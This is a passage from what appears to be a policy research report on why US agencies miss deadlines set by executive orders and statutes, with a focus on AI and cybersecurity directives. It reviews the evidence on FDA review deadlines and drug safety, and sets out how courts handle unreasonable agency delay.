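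An order also can't give an agency legal powers that Congress hasn't. An agency can write guidelines or a report without any new power, but a duty on AI developers has to be based on a statute or written into a contract, and it usually needs a rulemaking too. That rulemaking follows the same slow procedure whether the president or Congress asked for it. The contract rules under the 2021 order were about as late as many of the statutory rules.

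Outsiders also struggle to tell whether agencies are carrying out an order. The National Cyber Director's office kept its detailed records internal and released progress on only selected requirements. NIST stated in a fact sheet that it had completed all its assignments, and GAO's audit confirmed this, but only 35 months after Biden signed the order. Outsiders can't sue to enforce an order, so before an audit they mostly depend on what the White House and the agencies choose to report.

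Some orders don't last 35 months, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order after about 15. Cybersecurity directives have fared better. In 2025 NIST was working through another list of tasks with deadlines, this time under Trump's Executive Order 14306. The tasks included guidance on how to install security updates safely.

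## What predicts which deadlines will slip?

Agencies are most likely to miss a deadline when they are understaffed and have many other deadlines at the same time. Politics also matters, but it's harder to say how much. Nearly all the statistical evidence is about rules, because the Unified Agenda lists them, so applying it to reports and guidelines takes some guesswork.

### How much a deadline speeds an agency up

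Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, used federal records from the late 1980s to 2003 to compare rulemakings with and without deadlines. A deadline shortened a rulemaking by about 100 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service, at a time when the average rulemaking lasted 511 days. Gersen and O'Connell call the effect modest, and it is small compared with how late rules usually were. Agencies in their sample met only 27 percent of their deadlines. The average rule came out 386 days after its deadline, and the average significant rule 508 days after, according to their figures as quoted in Wu (2025), *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*.

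The 100-day difference is observational, and the true effect of a deadline could be larger, because Congress tends to attach deadlines to important rules, which probably take longer anyway. It could also be smaller if Congress picks rules that an agency has already started, as it did with seat belts in motor coaches. Most of the deadlines also fell on a handful of agencies, with more than 600 on EPA alone. The Commerce Department had hundreds, but it runs the national fisheries service as well as NIST, so its record is probably a poor guide to NIST's.

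How long a rule takes seems to depend more on which agency writes it than on whether it has a deadline. For rules without deadlines, the Department of Agriculture took 400 days on average and the Department of Health and Human Services took 817. That gap is about four times the effect of a deadline, although some of it must come from differences in what the two departments regulate.

In *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, Lavertu and Yackee (2014) checked whether rules that agencies proposed over a ten-year period became final, and how accurate the agencies' published target dates were. When a rule had a statutory deadline, agencies were more likely to set a target date, and so more likely to finish the rule. But their target dates for those rules were less accurate, and the rules came out later than forecast.

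Lavertu and Yackee measured delay against the agency's own forecast, which is a weak benchmark. An agency with a deadline set by law has good reason to publish an optimistic target, because a realistic one would announce that it will break the law. Some of the extra delay may therefore come from more optimistic forecasts. Groseclose's much smaller study of EPA found no such difference in delay.

*From Legislation to Regulation* (Yackee and Yackee, 2016) matched statutes to rules over a forty-year period and found that agencies were more likely to act when Congress required a rule than when it only permitted one. Overall, agencies issued binding rules in response to about 40 percent of authorizations, but many authorizations were optional, so the other 60 percent were not all failures to comply.

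Procedure explains less of the delay than one might expect. *Delay in Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined rulemaking by all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedural steps systematically slow agencies down. Half of all rules were final within 13 months, while a quarter took 41 months or longer. Rules that go through much the same steps can differ by years, so something else must account for much of the difference.

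### Politics

Agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and deadlines add to the effect. MacDonald and McGrath (2019) found this in *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and Unified Agenda entries from 1997 to 2014. They also found that Congress was more likely to write deadlines into law under unified government. They argue that a governing party expects to lose power eventually and wants its rules final before then, so it sets deadlines and uses congressional oversight to enforce them.

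The main weakness is that unified government was rare in those years, occurring mostly in 2003–2006 and 2009–2010, so anything else unusual about those periods, such as the financial crisis, could distort the result. Finishing faster is also different from finishing on time. Agencies did unusually well in 2000, when a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress. The many deadlines behind the poor figures for 2011 came from laws that a unified government had passed in 2010. A party in full control may speed up each rule and still set more deadlines than its agencies can meet.

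Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management decision. An agency head without enough staff to write every mandated rule has to choose which to write first. Bertelli and Doherty model that choice as limited by each rule's political feasibility and the agency's capacity, and test the model on every rule with a statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. They also separate administrative time from political time, since a delay of only three months might be decisive if an election falls within it.

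The sample contains only rules with deadlines, so it can help explain why some slip further than others but can't show whether a deadline helps. According to the retraction notice, the journal first published the wrong manuscript and later replaced it, so older citations may point to a version with a slightly different subtitle.

An agency may also delay on purpose. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter calls this "slow-rolling" and treats timing as one of several procedural tools officials can use to influence what happens to a rule. Deliberate delay is hard to tell apart from delay caused by a staff shortage. Porat, in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, uses the legal scholar Eric Biber's distinction between an agency that misses a date because it lacks the time and resources and one that has both but chooses not to act. Extra money would help only the first.

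These causes can be hard to separate, as delays in White House review show. OIRA's reviews averaged 51 days from 1994 to 2011, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews*. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in early 2013. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013) reports that current and former agency employees told researchers for ACUS that the main reason was reluctance to issue costly or controversial rules in an election year. They also blamed slower consultation between agencies and a smaller staff.

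### Staff and workload

In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) tried to separate the effects of politics and staffing on how long OIRA took to review more than 22,000 rules, and found that both mattered. Reviews took longer when the office was short of staff and overworked, and those shortages also kept the president from speeding up priority rules.

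This is strong evidence, but only about one office and one stage of the process. OIRA typically takes about two and a half months to review a rule, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, so a rule that is a year late would still be late even if the review were much faster. Review time matters more for a president's orders, which may allow only 90 days in total. OIRA can also go a long time without a confirmed head. Biden took 600 days to nominate one, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *When Might President Trump Nominate an OIRA Administrator?*, but an acting head can still run reviews, and it's unclear how much delay a vacancy adds.

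*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025), the broadest study of capacity, combines a survey of federal executives, more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. Bednar defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork that let an agency choose between policies and complete the required procedure. Agencies with less capacity were less likely to finish their rules, even after Bednar accounted for how much the president controlled the agency and cared about the rule. Presidents struggled to get rules out of low-capacity agencies whether or not they had firm control over them.

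Bednar measured whether agencies finished rules, not whether they finished on time, and an agency with plenty of experienced staff could still be late. The study also can't rule out that agencies with weak staffs get harder rules. But its result fits with Kennedy and Rudalevige, who found in different data that capable agencies responded more often to executive orders. Bednar also warns that an agency may find it harder to hire experienced people as the president's control over it grows, which might explain Kennedy's puzzling result that agencies with more political appointees responded less.

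A rule can fall behind schedule even when it is a presidential priority. In late 2025 EPA fell behind its schedule for repealing the endangerment finding, its conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. E&E News' *EPA falls behind schedule for repealing endangerment finding* lists possible causes, including a 43-day government shutdown, the loss of many staff, a reorganization and more than half a million public comments. A lobbyist told the outlet that these were "hard to disentangle". Most single cases have the same problem, so the large datasets are useful despite their flaws.

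### How tasks hold each other up

Statistical studies mostly treat each rule as a separate event. But an AI order gives agencies dozens of tasks at once, and some of the delay comes from how those tasks interact.

The simplest reason deadlines slip is that the same people have to meet several at once. Suppose a team needs two months of full-time work to write a guideline. It can easily meet one 90-day deadline, but if three guidelines are due in 90 days, it will finish them after two, four and six months, and two will be late whatever order it chooses. EPA faced a larger version of this problem in 2017, when two courts ordered it to finish rules for 33 categories of pollution source, with seven due by December 2018, twenty by March 2020 and six by June 2020 (Mastrodimos, 2023, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*).

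Meeting a deadline can also delay work that has none. According to Porat, Carpenter and Grimmer's study of drug approvals found that review deadlines led the Food and Drug Administration to put off other work. Gersen and O'Connell argue that deadlines in general move people from tasks without dates to tasks with them. Agencies might therefore carry out an AI order with 40 deadlines on time by putting off other work, and a count of the order's tasks would not show that delay.

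A task that needs several agencies is more likely to miss its deadline because any one agency can delay it. If five agencies each have an 80 percent chance of approving a text by the due date, and their chances are independent, all five will approve it on time only about a third of the time. The late contract rules under the 2021 cybersecurity order depended on several agencies.

A late task also delays anything that depends on it. If NIST had defined critical software two months late in 2021, CISA's 30 days to list it would have started two months late too. People writing an order can easily overlook some of these waits. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs OMB's approval and a round of public comment before it can send out certain surveys and forms. Approval can take six to nine months, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*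 (2026), so an agency that has 90 days to survey AI companies may miss its deadline while waiting for approval.

Some deadlines are impossible to meet because the work isn't funded. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide on the Energy Department's 2008 application to build a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly declined to fund the process. By 2012, the commission had already missed its deadline. The department had about $25 million left and estimated that it needed $14 million a month, as Mastrodimos explains.

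A new legal theory probably slows an agency too, but the evidence is limited, and none of the studies above measures this effect separately. Most of the laws an agency could use to regulate AI developers predate modern AI, so its lawyers have to argue that an old statute covers a new subject, and they know companies may sue. They therefore have reason to take longer over the legal explanation and the replies to public comments. EPA's lawyers faced a similar problem with the endangerment finding, because a weak reply to the comments could help challengers argue that the agency had made up its mind in advance.

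Political disagreement can stop a task entirely. Staff can work through a backlog, but they can't publish a rule that the agency's head or the White House does not want to issue. From outside, the two kinds of delay may look the same for months or years.

### Who is available to do the AI work?

AI tasks need people with unusual skills, and the government has advertised for few of them. Brookings found that agencies had posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, and just over 1,600 of them, just under 3 percent, explicitly mentioned AI. Such listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 percent of technical listings. Biden's 2023 AI order drove part of this growth. Officials expected to hire about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025.

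That growth has since reversed. Agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, when the Brookings study was published. The Trump administration also cut the federal workforce in early 2025, and new employees were the easiest to dismiss because they were on probation, which can last up to three years. At least a quarter of the AI listings dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them would have been on probation when the cuts came. Brookings could not tell how many lost their jobs for this reason. *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), a separate Brookings commentary, argues that the cuts may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI even as the White House ordered them to.

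Job listings are an imperfect measure of staff. One listing can lead to several hires or none, and an experienced policy analyst can write an adequate AI report without having "AI" in the job title. The study covers how agencies use AI, not how they write safety guidelines, though the two need some of the same people. An order with a 90-day deadline mostly has to rely on existing staff, because federal hiring is slow and agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts.

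The administration's main response has been the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technical staff for two-year terms. That may be long enough for a 90-day task, but it is less likely to be enough for a rule that takes three years to finish.

### The predictors, ranked by strength of evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each predictor, not how much delay it causes, which in most cases nobody has measured.

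1. **Weak capacity at the agency.** Bednar's study of rules and Bolton and colleagues' study of White House reviews reach the same conclusion with large samples, after taking politics into account. Neither measured missed deadlines directly.
2. **Many tasks due at once.** Compliance collapsed after Dodd-Frank and the Affordable Care Act, and OIRA's reviews slowed when its workload was heavy. There have only been a few such bursts, and they came with unusually hard rules.
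3. **An optional or loosely worded task.** Yackee and Yackee's forty years of data show that mandatory wording makes a rule more likely. They show less about whether it will be on time.
4. **A slow agency.** The differences between agencies are large but not stable. EPA met over 60 percent of its deadlines in Atherley's data, yet it missed 76 percent of those GAO checked under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.
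5. **No outside enforcement.** Agencies did much better with court-ordered dates for rules, but those rules were a narrow group. This predictor can't distinguish between tasks in an executive order, because outsiders can't enforce any of them.
6. **Political disagreement or divided government.** MacDonald and McGrath's results and the interviews about OIRA both support this, though the statistical result rests on a few periods and the interviews are recollections.
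7. **Dependence on another agency or an earlier task.** The logic is strong, but the evidence consists of individual cases such as the 2021 contract rules.
8. **A new legal theory.** This is plausible, but no study here tests it.

### Forecasting an invented order

Suppose a president signs an AI order with ten tasks. One small team at NIST has to write three of the documents, and the White House gives no agency extra money. The forecasts below are informed guesses based on these predictors and on what happened to similar tasks in 2021.

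| Task | Due | Main threat to the date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department report on AI and the power grid | 90 days | Little | On time |
| NIST guide to testing models, already in draft | 90 days | Little | On time |
| NIST guide to protecting models from theft | 90 days | Shares staff with the testing guide | A few months late |
| NIST guide to reporting AI incidents | 90 days | Shares staff with both other guides | Several months late |
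| OMB memo on buying AI | 120 days | Other agencies have to agree | Up to six months late |
| Commerce Department survey of AI developers | 90 days | Needs paperwork approval | At least three months late |
| CISA list of high-risk AI systems | 30 days after the incident guide | Waits for the guide; hard to define | Many months late |
| Five AI specialists hired at each large agency | 180 days | Slow hiring, few candidates | Partly done |
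| Proposed contract rule on reporting incidents | 180 days | Waits for the guide; several agencies | A year or more late |
| Proposed rule requiring developers to share test results | 180 days | Untested legal basis, opposition from companies | Late, and may never become final |

Two of the ten tasks are on time. A year after the signing, agencies would probably have finished seven, so an official could truthfully report that most of the order was complete.

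The NIST team affects five of the ten tasks, including the CISA list and the contract rule, which both depend on its incident guide. Adding a few people to that team might improve the forecast for four tasks, more than any other single change to the order would. It would not affect the rule on sharing test results, which depends on whether the government's lawyers think an old statute covers AI and whether the White House still wants the rule once companies have objected.

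## Does working to a deadline make the result worse?

Agencies probably do worse work when they rush, but the evidence is thin because testing this requires a way to tell good decisions from bad ones years later. The best evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has reviewed medicines under deadlines since the early 1990s and has records of which drugs later turned out to be dangerous.

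### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their applications, and in exchange the FDA promised to decide 90 percent of them on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, cut to 10 after 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average is presumably longer than the deadlines because the FDA still meets its deadline when it sends an application back to the company for more work.

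In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 percent were later withdrawn from the market or given a "black-box" warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

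The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed some too, and released the raw data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

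Studies like this usually report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about five, and the corrected ones give a little over three. But 15 percent of 88 is about 13 drugs and 5 percent of 226 is about 11, so the comparison depends on roughly two dozen drugs. Reclassifying a few of them could change the result a lot, which is why the argument over the data mattered.

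Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the work with more drugs and more controls. They first tested whether the deadlines changed when the FDA acted, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before 1992 there was no such peak. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the 12-month limit and moved to the tenth when the limit became 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

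They then looked at safety, using 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onward. Approvals counted as near-deadline if they came in the month of the deadline or the month before. The model controlled for the disease the drug treated, its priority status, the year, the company's experience, and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. The ranges below are calculated from the study's standard errors.

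| Later problem | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| End of sales of one form of the drug | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near the deadline also drew about 70 percent more safety alerts. The withdrawal figure is the most alarming but the least precise, because withdrawals are rare, and the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

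### Were the drugs rushed, or just harder to judge?

Drugs approved near a deadline could have more problems even if nobody hurried, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and use all the available time on doubtful ones. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times, and by comparing them with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. Both checks supported their result, but matching can't account for traits missing from the data, such as a reviewer's private doubts.

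People connected with the FDA have repeatedly disputed the finding. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-ran the 2012 analysis after correcting what they call clear errors and adding variables they thought it had wrongly omitted. The link between deadlines and safety problems was then neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal about the 2008 study, so neither side is disinterested.

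Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, argue that more time might not have helped. Drugs with priority status or an initial boxed warning were more likely to have serious problems later, but other easily measured information from the review generally didn't predict these problems. Their point is reasonable, but a rushed reviewer may skip things that are hard to measure, such as a long argument about dosage.

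*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which Nardinelli also co-wrote, with Begosh, Goldsmith and others, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. The two results can both be right despite appearing to conflict. In the corrected 2008 data, 28 percent of drugs came near a deadline. If hurrying raised their rate of serious problems from 5 to 15 percent and left the others alone, the overall rate would rise only to about 8 percent, which is hard to detect in a few hundred drugs. The overall rate would also stay the same if hurrying did no harm and the hard cases had simply collected near the deadline.

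Looking at dates unrelated to the drug is a better way to separate hurry from difficulty. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, nearly 19 percent of the year's total, although no formal deadline falls then. Approvals also rise before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither rise appears in the other region. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and Europe, though the American estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

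Cohen and colleagues checked the most likely alternative explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a lenient December review. The problems were worse in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December. These findings concern rushing in general rather than legal deadlines, but they make it more plausible that rushing causes some of the damage.

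A rushed review could still do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have been good overall.

Agencies can also speed things up by giving a project more attention. Since 2012 the FDA's breakthrough programme has offered companies close guidance from senior regulators while they develop promising drugs. The programme cut late-stage development time by 23 percent, and the drugs were as safe as comparable ones afterwards, according to ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025). Most of the time saved came from better-designed trials, before the FDA's review began, so the programme doesn't show that reviewers can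 safely hurry.

### Rules that take effect before anyone comments

When an agency writes a rule in a hurry, the easiest step to drop is the public comment period. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies were more likely to issue interim final rules when they faced a deadline. In GAO's 2026 review, agencies claimed "good cause" for skipping the proposed rule on 82 major interim rules. For 53 of these, their reasons included impracticability, which is the usual reason when a deadline is close.

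The public can still comment after an agency issues an interim rule. Agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules that GAO reviewed, and received some on 109. They later issued final versions of 52 rules, and documented that they had considered the comments for 49 of those. But they never issued final versions of the other 64, so it is unclear whether the comments on those rules changed anything.

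Agencies may also do less analysis. Of the 128 expedited rules in the review, only 85, or 66 percent, included information on their costs and benefits. Most of that shortfall comes from the pandemic, when agencies reported economic effects for 18 of 55 COVID-19 relief rules. Thirty of the 55 set terms for a single emergency loan program. Among interim rules issued before and after the emergency, 93 percent included the information. GAO did not assess the quality of the information and had no comparison group of ordinary rules. Its figures show that agencies skip analysis in an emergency, but not how an ordinary deadline affects it.

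Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of EPA's regulatory impact analyses, which set out a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. According to Porat's summary, the analyses were better when EPA had more time to work on a rule and when OIRA had more time to review it. *Presidential Priorities, Congressional Control*, a study in *Public Choice*, used similar scores and concluded that presidential directives and statutory deadlines both weaken agencies' ability and incentive to do good economic analysis. It singles out hastily adopted interim final rules.

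OIRA also spends less time on rules with deadlines. Fraas, who worked there for decades, recalled that reviewers facing a court deadline could examine only a few broad issues, so a serious flaw might get through. Fraas also thought these rules were more complicated than most, which makes a short review riskier. But complicated rules might have more flaws however long the review took, so, as with the drug studies, it is hard to tell whether the deadline caused them.

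A thin analysis matters most when a rule affects people its drafters didn't consider. Porat's example is an EPA rule on oil spills that also covered dairy farms, because milk contains animal fat. The rule could have required farmers to plan for spilled milk. Porat suggests that limits on analysis might explain cases like this, but does not show that a deadline caused this one.

An agency may write its analysis after it has decided what to do, so a poor analysis doesn't necessarily mean a poor rule. The White House can also speed up a rule by asking for less analysis. Shapiro (2025) argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that OIRA's October 2025 memo on faster deregulation does this.

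### Work that gets pushed aside

A deadline can also harm work that isn't subject to it. Biber (2008) argues that a court-ordered deadline in effect moves an agency's limited staff and money to a task it had ranked lower, possibly at the expense of something more important. Abbott (1987) argues that the same thing happens within a single rule, because an agency that has lost a lawsuit over one issue will concentrate on that issue. Porat gives the example of a suit by New York over energy standards for furnaces. If the court considers only whether the standards are strict enough, the agency may neglect their effect on competition among manufacturers.

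Both arguments are theoretical. Porat's empirical support is Carpenter and Grimmer's work on the FDA, but Cohen and colleagues list an earlier paper by the same pair as theory. Deadlines very plausibly displace other work, but nobody seems to have measured how valuable that work was.

A task without a deadline, however, may never get done. Lavertu and Yackee found that agencies were more likely to finish rules with statutory deadlines. The 64 interim rules with no final version are a good example of work left unfinished. Agencies typically say they will respond to significant comments in a later final rule, but usually nothing requires them to do so by a set date. Some of these rules were temporary and may not have needed a final version, so the count may overstate the neglect.

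The two sides disagree mainly about how well agencies choose their own priorities. A deadline set by a president or Congress makes things worse if it takes time from more urgent work, but it helps if the agency would otherwise have spent that time on routine business or avoided a subject its leaders found awkward. A new subject like AI safety has few established staff to argue for it inside an agency, so it may be more likely than most to be neglected without a deadline. The benefit of a deadline shrinks as an order adds more of them.

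### How much of this applies to guidance?

None of these studies measured the quality of guidelines or reports, the usual products of AI directives. Their evidence about incentives probably carries over best. Carpenter and colleagues note that everyone can see a missed deadline, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. This contrast is even sharper for guidance. Doctors and drug companies report adverse reactions to medicines, but no equivalent system exists for reporting harm from a bad guideline on testing AI models.

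The damage from rushing also seems likely to be similar. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hurried FDA reviewers cut back on outside advice and careful labeling at the end of the process. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. An agency with 90 days to write a technical guideline would be tempted to save time in the same way, by consulting fewer outsiders and leaving less time to respond to them. It could usually do so legally, because most guidance is exempt from notice and comment.

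The evidence on cost-benefit analysis applies less well to voluntary guidelines, which seldom need such an analysis. Guidance is also easier to correct than a drug approval or a rule, so an agency can publish a rough version on time and improve it later. This works only if the agency does revise it, and the revision usually has no deadline.

The biggest difference between the FDA's deadlines and those in executive orders is the penalty for missing them. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, whereas an agency that misses a date in an executive order usually risks little more than embarrassment. It can therefore choose to be late when the work isn't ready. CISA did something like this when it delayed its list of critical software because it had doubts about the data. GAO tracked whether the list existed, but not whether the extra three years improved it.

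## What can a court do when an agency is late?

A court can order an agency to finish overdue work, but it can't write the rule or tell the agency what to put in it. The power comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". A plaintiff has to show that they were personally harmed and that the law required the agency to do a definite task, then persuade the judge that the delay has gone on too long. Suits over most AI directives would fail before a judge considered the delay.

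### Who can sue, and over what

Plaintiffs need standing, meaning an injury of their own that the delay causes and a court order could relieve. Wanting the government to obey the law is not enough. Sylvester's example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set national standards for driver's licenses after the September 11 attacks. Federal agencies were supposed to stop accepting older licenses in May 2008, but by 2022 the government had postponed the date to May 2025. Travelers who thought the delay made flying more dangerous would probably have lacked standing, because they shared that risk with everyone else. A business that lost money because of the delay would have had a better chance.

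Judges have been more willing to grant standing in cases about wildlife. When environmental groups sued the Fish and Wildlife Service over late decisions on endangered species, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted their wish to "use, observe, and study" the plants and animals as grounds for standing, according to CP&DR, a publication on California planning.

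The plaintiff also has to identify a "discrete agency action" that the law requires and the agency failed to take. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The alliance had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect. A statute required the bureau to keep such land suitable for preservation. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the statute set a goal and left the bureau to decide how to reach it. If judges enforced goals like that, they would have to keep deciding whether the bureau was doing enough.

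The alliance also relied on promises in the bureau's land plans. The justices treated these as statements of what the bureau meant to do if it had the money and no more pressing work. An agency's published AI strategy would probably be no easier to enforce in court.

A statutory deadline for a rule easily passes the test. The justices cited as an example a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. A court could have ordered the FCC to issue those rules promptly, but could not have chosen their content.

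Many statutes are less clear than that, and small differences in wording can decide a case. The Congressional Research Service describes a suit over river herring and shad that failed because the statute provided only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" write a plan to protect them. In another case, the Interior Department started reviewing its environmental procedures after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and then did nothing for more than six years. The statute required agencies to "continue to review" their procedures, and the court found no duty to finish the review.

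Vague wording doesn't always defeat a suit, though. A law from 2000 told two agencies to "make every effort" to set rules for sightseeing flights over national parks within two years of the first application. Judge Griffith (2020), writing for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found that applications at 25 parks had been waiting for nearly two decades, and the court ordered the agencies to act. Flight rules are a definite product, so a judge can tell whether they exist, whereas a review can go on indefinitely. Many AI directives tell agencies to "prioritize" or "streamline" something, which makes them more like the review.

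### What happens once the date has passed

Appeals courts disagree about whether a judge has to act when an agency misses a statutory deadline. The view that a judge must act comes from a case about the Rio Grande silvery minnow. The Interior Department missed a March 1, 1995 deadline to define the minnow's critical habitat, the area that federal projects must not destroy. The next month Congress banned spending on such decisions for about a year. When funding resumed, the department had 243 species awaiting a final decision on whether to list them as endangered. It sorted the backlog into three tiers and put habitat decisions in the lowest one.

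In 1997, two environmental groups sued the Interior Department for missing a legal deadline. The department admitted breaking the law but asked to put the case on hold until October 1999, and the trial judge agreed. The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999). It reasoned that neither the department nor the courts had a choice, because Congress had written that the department "shall" decide by a certain date and that courts "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld. The court rejected lack of money as an excuse but allowed some flexibility in setting a new date, which had to reflect how much work remained.

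The D.C. Circuit treats a missed deadline as important but not decisive. It weighs six considerations, known as the TRAC factors after a 1984 case about telephone charges:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has set a timetable, it helps define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when it affects people's health and welfare than when it affects only economic interests.
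4. The court considers how an order would affect the agency's other work, especially anything more urgent.
5. The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The court can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency did nothing improper.

An agency can miss a deadline set by law and still win in court because an order would disrupt its other work. In 1991, Barr Laboratories sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) over a 180-day limit for deciding on generic drugs. The FDA admitted violating the limit repeatedly, but it was behind on all such applications. An order would have moved Barr to the front of the line and everyone else back one place. The judges declined to issue one, calling the agency's budget flexibility "not for us to hijack", according to Citeline, a pharmaceutical news publisher. A lawyer for the drug industry nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times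 (*Court Rejects Plea on Generic Drugs*) that the opinion was an important step toward better performance at the FDA.

The D.C. Circuit also sometimes orders a late agency to act. EPA registered a new pesticide in 2014 without first checking whether it would harm endangered species, as the law requires. In 2017 the court told EPA to do the check. Judge Tatel (2022) wrote for the court that EPA still had not done it. EPA promised a result by September 2023, but the judges weighed the TRAC factors and issued an order anyway, as the law blog Notice & Comment explains. The order still gave EPA about ten more months.

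According to Sylvester, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits have followed the Tenth, while the Eighth has followed the D.C. Circuit. Wu calls the strict approach an outlier, which seems too dismissive because three appeals courts use it, including the Ninth, which covers California and most of the leading AI companies. But many statutes send challenges to the D.C. Circuit, sometimes exclusively. The Supreme Court had not settled the disagreement by 2024, and litigants were still asking it to do so in early 2026.

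Most commentators cited here dislike the balancing approach. Sant'Ambrogio (2012) calls the courts' treatment of delay "ad hoc, incoherent, and difficult to apply consistently". Sylvester argues that a judge who weighs priorities after Congress has set a date is overruling Congress. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a related argument in its brief in *Mehneh v. Rubio*, a case about a delayed visa decision. It argues that the balancing factors may suit mandamus, an older court order for compelling officials to act, but that courts wrongly extended them to suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes relief mandatory.

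That reading of the statute is persuasive, but a strict rule would not have solved the problem in Barr's case. If every application is late, ordering the agency to decide one of them does nothing about the backlog. The two approaches also differ less in practice than in theory, because a judge who must order the agency to act can still set a generous new deadline.

If Congress set no date, most courts use the TRAC factors and usually defer to the agency. One survey of the case law, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that courts often lose patience after two or three years. One court held that three years was too long for a rule on ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas that workers were breathing, and gave the agency 30 days to propose one. In the original TRAC case, the FCC had taken five years over telephone charges, but the court accepted its assurance that it was now moving quickly.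 The difference suggests that a suit over an AI duty without a date would be more likely to succeed if the plaintiff could tie the duty to physical danger.

### What the order can require

A judge usually sets a new deadline. The judge may also require interim steps or progress reports, and can give extra time if the agency is acting in good faith and can't finish sooner. If the agency ignores the order, the judge can hold it or its officials in contempt, but penalties are extremely rare. Wu cites research that found only four cases in which judges briefly jailed federal officials.

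An agency can satisfy the order with poor work, as the minnow's case shows. The Fish and Wildlife Service defined the habitat in 1999, but it did a short environmental assessment instead of the full impact statement. Water users and others challenged the result. A district judge ordered the agency to prepare the full statement and issue a new designation within 120 days, and the appeals court agreed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Middle Rio Grande Conservancy Dist. v. Norton* (2002). The agency had to redo its work more than seven years after the original deadline. The deadline suit didn't prevent the mistake, though haste may not have caused it.

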